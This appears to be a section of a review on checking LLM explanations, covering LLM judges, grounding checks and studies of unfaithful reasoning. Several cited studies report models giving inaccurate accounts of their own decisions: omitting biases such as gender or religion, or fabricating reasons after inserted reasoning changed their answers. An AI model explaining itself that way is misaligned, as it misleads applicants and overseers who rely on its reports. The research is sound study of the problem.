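One way to deal with an unreliable LLM is to ask several and trust them when they agree. *FAITH* provides some of the best evidence for this approach. Before building the main dataset, the researchers had at least two financial experts decide whether each of 1,124 numbers from nine companies' reports could be worked out from the tables and surrounding text. A senior reviewer settled disagreements. Agreement between the experts, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.905. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the same question, which is close to asking whether a numerical claim is derivable.

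| Answers from the three LLMs | Number of cases | Experts: answerable | Experts: not answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three: not answerable | 627 | 1 | 626 |
| Two: not answerable | 175 | 11 | 164 |
| Two: answerable | 35 | 12 | 23 |
| All three: answerable | 287 | 276 | 11 |

When all three LLMs agreed, they were right in 626 of the 627 cases they called unanswerable and 276 of the 287 they called answerable. When only two of the three considered a number answerable, the experts agreed in 12 of 35 cases. The researchers therefore kept a number in their main dataset only if all three LLMs considered it answerable. They acknowledge that this may remove the hardest cases, so error rates on the main dataset may be too low.

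The 11 numbers that all three LLMs wrongly considered answerable show why agreement needs care. The experts found 824 numbers unanswerable, and on these the LLMs gave the wrong answer 9.8% of the time on average. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong together in at most

824 × 0.098³ ≈ 0.8 cases

This is the maximum because, for a given average, the product of three error rates is largest when they are equal. Eleven is about 14 times this maximum. Some numbers may be harder to judge than others, and the experts may have been wrong about a few. Either way, agreement among three LLMs is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent checkers would be.

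The same study shows how such a mistake can arise. One report stated that a fund had bought a 90% interest in a venture for $20.2 million, and that the venture had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. The researchers hid the $20.2 million figure. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took 90% of the centre's purchase price and answered $55.9 million. They overlooked the mortgage, which could be worked out from a table. Gemini 2.5 Pro subtracted the mortgage and got the right answer, but a majority vote would have chosen $55.9 million.

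LLMs from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they are likely to pick up the same shortcuts and assumptions. This is a particular danger for explanations of decisions. If an LLM writes that short employment counted against the applicant, contrary to the attributions, it is probably relying on common sense. Other LLMs judging the explanation may accept the error for the same reason.

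Judges that share a model and a prompt are even less independent. Chen and colleagues compared their judge with a version that had the same prompt plus three worked examples. Measured against the original judge's labels, the new version was right 93.0% of the time. Measured against human labels, it was right only 73.8% of the time. We can work out how many mistakes the two judges shared. The original was wrong on 25.1% of the answers and the new version on 26.2%, and they disagreed on 7.0%. With only two possible labels, exactly one judge is wrong whenever they disagree. The share of answers on which both were wrong is therefore

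(25.1% + 26.2% − 7.0%) / 2 ≈ 22%

Even when the two judges agreed, they were right only about 76% of the time, hardly better than either alone. A detector that Chen and colleagues trained on human labels scored slightly lower against the judge's labels than against human ones. Researchers who test one LLM judge against labels from a similar one could easily mistake it for a nearly perfect detector.

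High agreement among judges can be mistaken for evidence that their scores are correct. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025), five LLMs scored 100 explanations of why a model had given its answers. The paper cites a Fleiss's kappa of 0.85 as evidence that the scores were reliable. But two of the five judges were versions of Gemini, and the comparison with people was small and informal, so there is little evidence that the scores were correct.

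An LLM judge that gives the same verdict each time isn't necessarily accurate either. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) put the same questions to each of three LLM judges five times. Their verdicts stayed consistent, even though their reasons changed. The paper also compared the judges' majority votes with those of three human annotators. Both groups had the correct answers to refer to, which makes the task easier than a grounding check. On two sets of factual questions, the judges' estimates of how often a model was right were within three points of the human ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they were up to seven points lower than the human ones. The human annotators also found this set harder and agreed with each other less.

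### Testing a judge on both types of error

Few studies test whether a judge can assess intrinsic and extrinsic errors separately. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, as the judge. The judge scored each response from 0 to 100 for one type of error at a time and gave a reason for each score.

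| Test of the judge | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that human raters accepted as correct and complete | 95% of 20 | 90% of 20 |
| Pairs of responses that human raters put in the same order | 85% | 100% |
| Median difference from an expert's score (25 responses each) | 3 points | 5 points |
| Rank correlation with the expert's scores | 0.60 | 0.79 |

These results are encouraging but limited. For the 20 intrinsic cases, the 95% interval around the 90% is 70% to 97%. Asking people whether they accept a judge's reasons is also a fairly weak test, because a fluent explanation can persuade them that a wrong verdict is right, so the expert's independent scores are better evidence.

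Most of the responses the expert scored were bad, because Lee and colleagues had chosen prompts that provoked high hallucination scores. The judge gave 41 of the 50 responses at least 80 points, and the expert did the same for 35 of those 41. This suggests that the judge detects serious failures, but we can learn little from it about how often the judge would wrongly flag a good explanation. False alarms matter most when errors are rare, as they are likely to be in a strong LLM's explanations.

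Lee and colleagues call an error intrinsic if the model misinterprets the task or reasons incorrectly, whether or not the result contradicts the source. The 100% they report for intrinsic pairs is therefore not evidence that the judge can recognise a sentence that contradicts a table of attributions.

A claim-by-claim check flagged fewer responses than the judge did. The judge placed 757 of 1,000 responses in its category for strong hallucination. When the researchers used a model to help compare each factual claim with the source, they found at least one unsupported claim in 577 responses. The judge therefore put at least 180 responses in its strong category even though the check found no unsupported claims in them. Some of these responses may have drawn a bad inference from supported facts, which would be an intrinsic error by this definition. In others, the judge may have been wrong, or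 the check may have missed an unsupported claim.

Lee and colleagues don't treat the judge's scores as ground truth, and other judges used the scale differently. They sorted each judge's scores into three groups, and the group for strong hallucinations began at 76 for Llama 3.1 8B but at 67 for OpenAI's o3. A score of 70 would therefore count as a weak hallucination from Llama and a strong one from o3. To turn these scores into a hallucination rate for explanations, researchers would need human labels for a sample of ordinary explanations, including many without errors. They would also need to report the judge's misses and false alarms separately for each type of hallucination.

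## Does an explanation that passes the check show how the decision was made?

No, an explanation can report every input correctly and still give the wrong reason for the decision, because the inputs rarely show how a model used them.

### A refusal that depended on the postcode

Suppose the lender lets an LLM make the decision itself. The application lists an income of 28,000, a debt of 12,000 and a postcode. The LLM refuses the loan and writes, "The applicant owes 12,000, which is more than 40% of their income." The lender then edits the application and runs it again:

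| Change to the application | Decision |
|---|---|
| None | refused |
| Debt cut to 4,000 | refused |
| Different postcode | approved |

The refusal depended on the postcode, and cutting the debt did not change the decision. The explanation still passes the check because everything in it follows from the application, but it misleads the applicant.

The check wouldn't work any better if the LLM had written "I refused the loan because of the debt". The application doesn't show why the LLM refused, so a strict annotator would have to label that claim extrinsic, along with every other reason a model gives for its own decision, even the correct ones. For any such explanation to pass, annotators have to accept a reason whenever the fact it cites is in the inputs. They then leave the most important part of the explanation unchecked, which is whether that fact led to the decision.

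A table of attributions helps, because it is meant to show how much each item counted. If it gave the postcode -0.40 and the debt -0.30, "Debt was the main reason" would be an intrinsic error. But "Debt counted against the applicant" would still pass, because a grounding check covers only the claims in the explanation. To catch the omission of the postcode, researchers would need a separate rule that the explanation must mention the items with the largest attributions.

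Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Accurate details from the person's file would make it more convincing.

### True reasons that fail the check

An explanation can also fail the check even when it gives the real reason for the decision. Suppose the LLM had learned from its training data that people in that postcode often miss repayments, refused the loan for that reason, and gave that reason in its explanation. The lender would learn exactly what had gone wrong, but the claim would be an extrinsic error because the application contains nothing about repayment rates.

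Models often have to rely on beliefs that aren't in their inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* mentions the question of whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A model's answer depends on what it believes a dollar bill weighs, so a faithful explanation would have to include a figure that isn't in the question.

An explanation with an intrinsic error can still give the real reason for an answer. When InstructGPT attributed 64 chapters to the wrong manga series and answered 64, it may have misread the passage. If so, its explanation contradicted the passage but accurately described how it reached the answer.

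### What explanations leave out

People rarely list every cause when they explain something. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's example, someone says that eating less beef helps the climate because cattle emit methane. Most listeners would accept this, although deforestation matters too. An omission misleads when the missing factor mattered more than the stated ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that leaving out a biased factor can make a model look unbiased.

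Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They wrote biased prompts that affected the models' answers, and Kunz and Kuhlmann report that the explanations never mentioned the biases. In another test, models had to choose between two people on ambiguous evidence, and they could choose according to a stereotype and then cite the evidence as their reason.

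Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, illustrate this with two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, and candidate B was a 26-year-old woman with excellent problem-solving skills. GPT-3.5 chose B 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose A, now the woman, 70% of the time. More than 80% of the explanations cited traits or skills and more than 60% cited age, but none cited gender. One explanation was that the question mentioned problem-solving skills only for B, which is true and would therefore pass a grounding check.

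Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar omissions in loan decisions. They had an LLM suggest characteristics that might affect a decision, then write two versions of each application that differed only in one of these characteristics. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rejected one version and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was the ratio of debt to income, and its explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason.

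One pair proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. But random changes should favour each version about equally often. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with a p-value below one in a million. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

An effect this small suggests that religion made no difference to most of the decisions, and explanations that left it out would be right in those cases. But nobody could tell from a single explanation whether religion had affected the decision.

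An LLM that rewrites an application to change one characteristic may change others too. Arcuschin and colleagues removed 42% of the suggested characteristics after a quality check, but some flawed pairs probably remained. They also counted a factor as cited if the explanation dismissed it as irrelevant. The method would therefore miss an explanation that falsely denied a factor's influence, which is arguably worse than omitting the factor.

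### Facts that made little difference

An explanation can also cite true facts that hardly affected the decision. To find such cases, Matton and colleagues removed one piece of information at a time from a question, collected 50 answers to each version and estimated how much the answers shifted. They measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

effect = Σ P′(y) × ln[P′(y) / P(y)]

*P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question, and *P*′(*y*) is its probability after the change. If a model originally chooses one of two answers 90% of the time, a change that lowers this to 60% has an effect of 0.31, and a change that lowers it to 77% has an effect of 0.07.

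One question, from a medical licensing exam, described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. It asked for the best long-term treatment. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

| Information about the patient | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
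| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The question gives the patient's blood pressure and pulse, so an explanation that cites them correctly is grounded. But those two readings affected the answer much less than her mental status, which Claude never mentioned.

A fact may still have played a part in the decision even if changing it has little effect. If an applicant's debt and income would each be enough for a refusal, changing either one alone makes no difference, even though the model may have used both. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when pieces of information are related. Their estimates are also rough. Each question's score is the correlation between effects and citation rates, and the score for this one was -0.27, with an interval from -0.75 to 0.22.

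### Inputs that misdescribe the system

When a separate system makes the decision, the LLM's explanation depends on the information it receives about that system. If the lender's file overstates the debt and the scoring model used that file, an explanation citing the debt may still be right about why the model refused the loan. Wrong attributions are a bigger problem because they misrepresent the decision itself.

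The risk is greatest when the inputs come from a surrogate, such as the decision tree that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate their rescue agents. One way to judge a surrogate is by its fidelity, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately it reproduces the original model's decisions. If a tree agrees with a scoring model on 95% of applications, it reaches a different decision on the other 5%, so its path can't explain the model's decisions in those cases.

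Even perfect agreement between two models' predictions doesn't show that they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers who rely on such agreement assume it does. Suppose that everyone in the lender's data with heavy debts lives in one postcode, and nobody else does. A tree that uses only debt would then make the same predictions as a scoring model that uses only postcodes. An LLM that described the tree correctly would give debt as the reason, and its explanation would pass the check. The predictions would differ only if someone with heavy debts applied from another postcode, or someone without heavy debts applied from that one.

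Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations always lose some information because they approximate the model's reasoning. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, instead of asking whether it is faithful or not.

### Altering a model's reasoning

Many recent LLMs write out a reasoning trace before they answer. Researchers can insert a reason into the trace, see whether the answer changes, and then ask the model to explain its answer. If the inserted reason changed the answer, they know an honest explanation should mention it.

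In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." For each question, there was an item the models almost always listed, such as Einstein for this one. The researchers inserted a reason for leaving that item out, written as if it were the model's own thought. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. They then asked why the item was missing.

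An LLM judge labelled each reply a disclosure if it gave the inserted reason, a fabrication if it gave a different one, or an evasion if it was too vague to give any. Three people also labelled 500 of the replies. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.87 overall, and the judge matched their majority label 93.6% of the time.

| Model | Item still listed: extreme reason | Item still listed: plausible reason | Disclosed: extreme reason | Disclosed: plausible reason |
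|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted reason, the models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the insertions changed their answers. The models rarely disclosed an extreme reason, and only Qwen3-235B usually disclosed a plausible one.

Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. The paper describes the follow-up question as being for changed answers, but it counts 30,000 follow-ups, one for every response with an inserted reason. The models may therefore sometimes have been asked why an item was missing when it was still on the list. If none of those replies counted as disclosures, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the plausible reason in about 63% of its changed answers (35.3 / 56.4). For extreme reasons, the same correction raises its rate only to about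 7%. In the conversations the paper prints in full, a system prompt also told the model that users couldn't see its trace, which may have discouraged disclosure.

A grounding check could easily accept the fabricated explanation in these replies and reject the true one. In one conversation, DeepSeek-R1 said it had left out Einstein partly to represent a wider range of fields. An annotator might accept this because the list included the computer scientist Alan Turing. In another reply, a model admitted that its private reasoning contained an irrational instruction to avoid Einstein. Annotators who saw only the question and the list would have to label this admission extrinsic. Those who also saw the trace could label both replies correctly, but they might still accept the fabrication because DeepSeek-R1's trace does mention the range of fields.

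Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, used a similar method to test whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer. They inserted flawed reasoning into the traces of twelve open-weight models on 7,186 problems in mathematics, code, law and other areas. A model counted as faithful only if its reasoning and answer agreed, both with and without the insertion, or it explained any change between them. The insertion also had to change either the model's later reasoning or its answer.

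By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion. For example, a model might continue with a faulty calculation and then give the right answer without pointing out the mistake, so the written calculation can't be how it got that answer. Only 24.2% of outputs for code and 28.1% for mathematics were faithful, compared with 70.2% for legal questions.

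However, the definition also penalises some good behaviour. If a model points out the planted mistake and returns to its original conclusion, the output counts as unfaithful because neither the reasoning nor the answer has changed. The 49.7% is therefore not the share of explanations that would mislead a reader.

Han and colleagues found that accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness, with a correlation of only 0.09 after adjusting for model and task. Training may be part of the reason. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the share of faithful outputs from 60.1% to 46.3% in one model family and from 61.4% to 50.9% in another. Han and colleagues suggest that this kind of training rewards the format and the final answer, but not whether the reasoning leads to that answer.

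### Predicting a model's other decisions

Another test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do with a related input, which *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls counterfactual simulatability. Someone who reads that an application was refused because of debt would expect the LLM to approve the same application with a debt of 4,000. In the postcode example, the LLM refuses again, so the explanation fails this test even though it passed the grounding check.

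The prediction is harder when the output is a longer text. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into separate points and wrote new inputs to which the explanation should apply. They measured the share of expected points that appeared in the model's new output. For GPT-4 Turbo, this share averaged 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the answer.

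The medical result is weak evidence because the human annotators judged only 15 explanations for each task. The LLM that split the explanations into points made mistakes in 43% of the medical ones, and only 52 of the 90 new medical inputs were suitable for the test.

A high score doesn't prove that the explanation helped, either. Most people could guess that a news summary will mention the main event. Madsen and colleagues raise this problem, noting that it is hard to make sure people use the explanation and not their own knowledge of the world. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* deals with it by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation:

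gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 70% of the decisions correctly without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Five LLMs served as observers. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same comparison with human users as well as LLM judges.

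Much of the gain, however, doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and the other four families kept more than 90% of theirs. The second model had no access to the first one's reasoning, so only the difference between the two gains is evidence of self-knowledge.

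Some explanations were also much more misleading than the averages suggest. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made wrong predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the groups, it swerved into the men. The numbers were equal, so a grounding check would have found nothing wrong with that part of the explanation.

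Some explanations contain a prediction that anyone with access to the model can test. If the LLM wrote "I would have approved the loan if the debt had been 9,000", the lender could change the figure and run the application again. A grounding check would label this claim extrinsic, because the application doesn't show what the LLM would have done. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit texts just enough to change their own predictions. Larger models were substantially more likely to succeed. The researchers conclude that such explanations can be useful, but that users should test their reliability.

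### Which uses need which test?

Grounding checks are still worth doing. Suppose a refusal letter gives the debt as 15,000 when the file lists 12,000. Either the model misread the file, and the decision may be wrong too, or it read the file correctly and made the error only in the letter. Either way, someone needs to look into it. Tests of causal faithfulness take far more work, since they require access to the model and often thousands of runs.

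Sometimes a grounding check is nearly enough. If the lender uses a simple scorecard that adds up points for each item, the table of points is the decision process. An explanation that reports the table correctly and names the items that cost the applicant the most points gives the real reasons. More complex systems, and other uses, need more:

| Use | What to test |
|---|---|
| Putting a simple scorecard's result into words | grounding, and whether the text mentions the most important items |
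| Writing refusal letters for a complex scoring model | both of these, and whether the attributions match the model's behaviour |
| Looking for discrimination | whether decisions change when only one characteristic changes |
| Predicting how a model will treat new cases | simulatability, compared with predictions made without the explanation |
| Teaching someone why an answer is right | factuality, and grounding if the lesson is based on a supplied text |

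Causal faithfulness matters least in teaching. Kunz and Kuhlmann imagine someone explaining that 12 divided by 4 is 3 because four people who share 12 slices of pizza get three each. A child can learn from this explanation no matter how the person or model worked out the answer. But US law requires a lender's refusal letter to give the real reasons, so the lender has to test the system as well as the letter.
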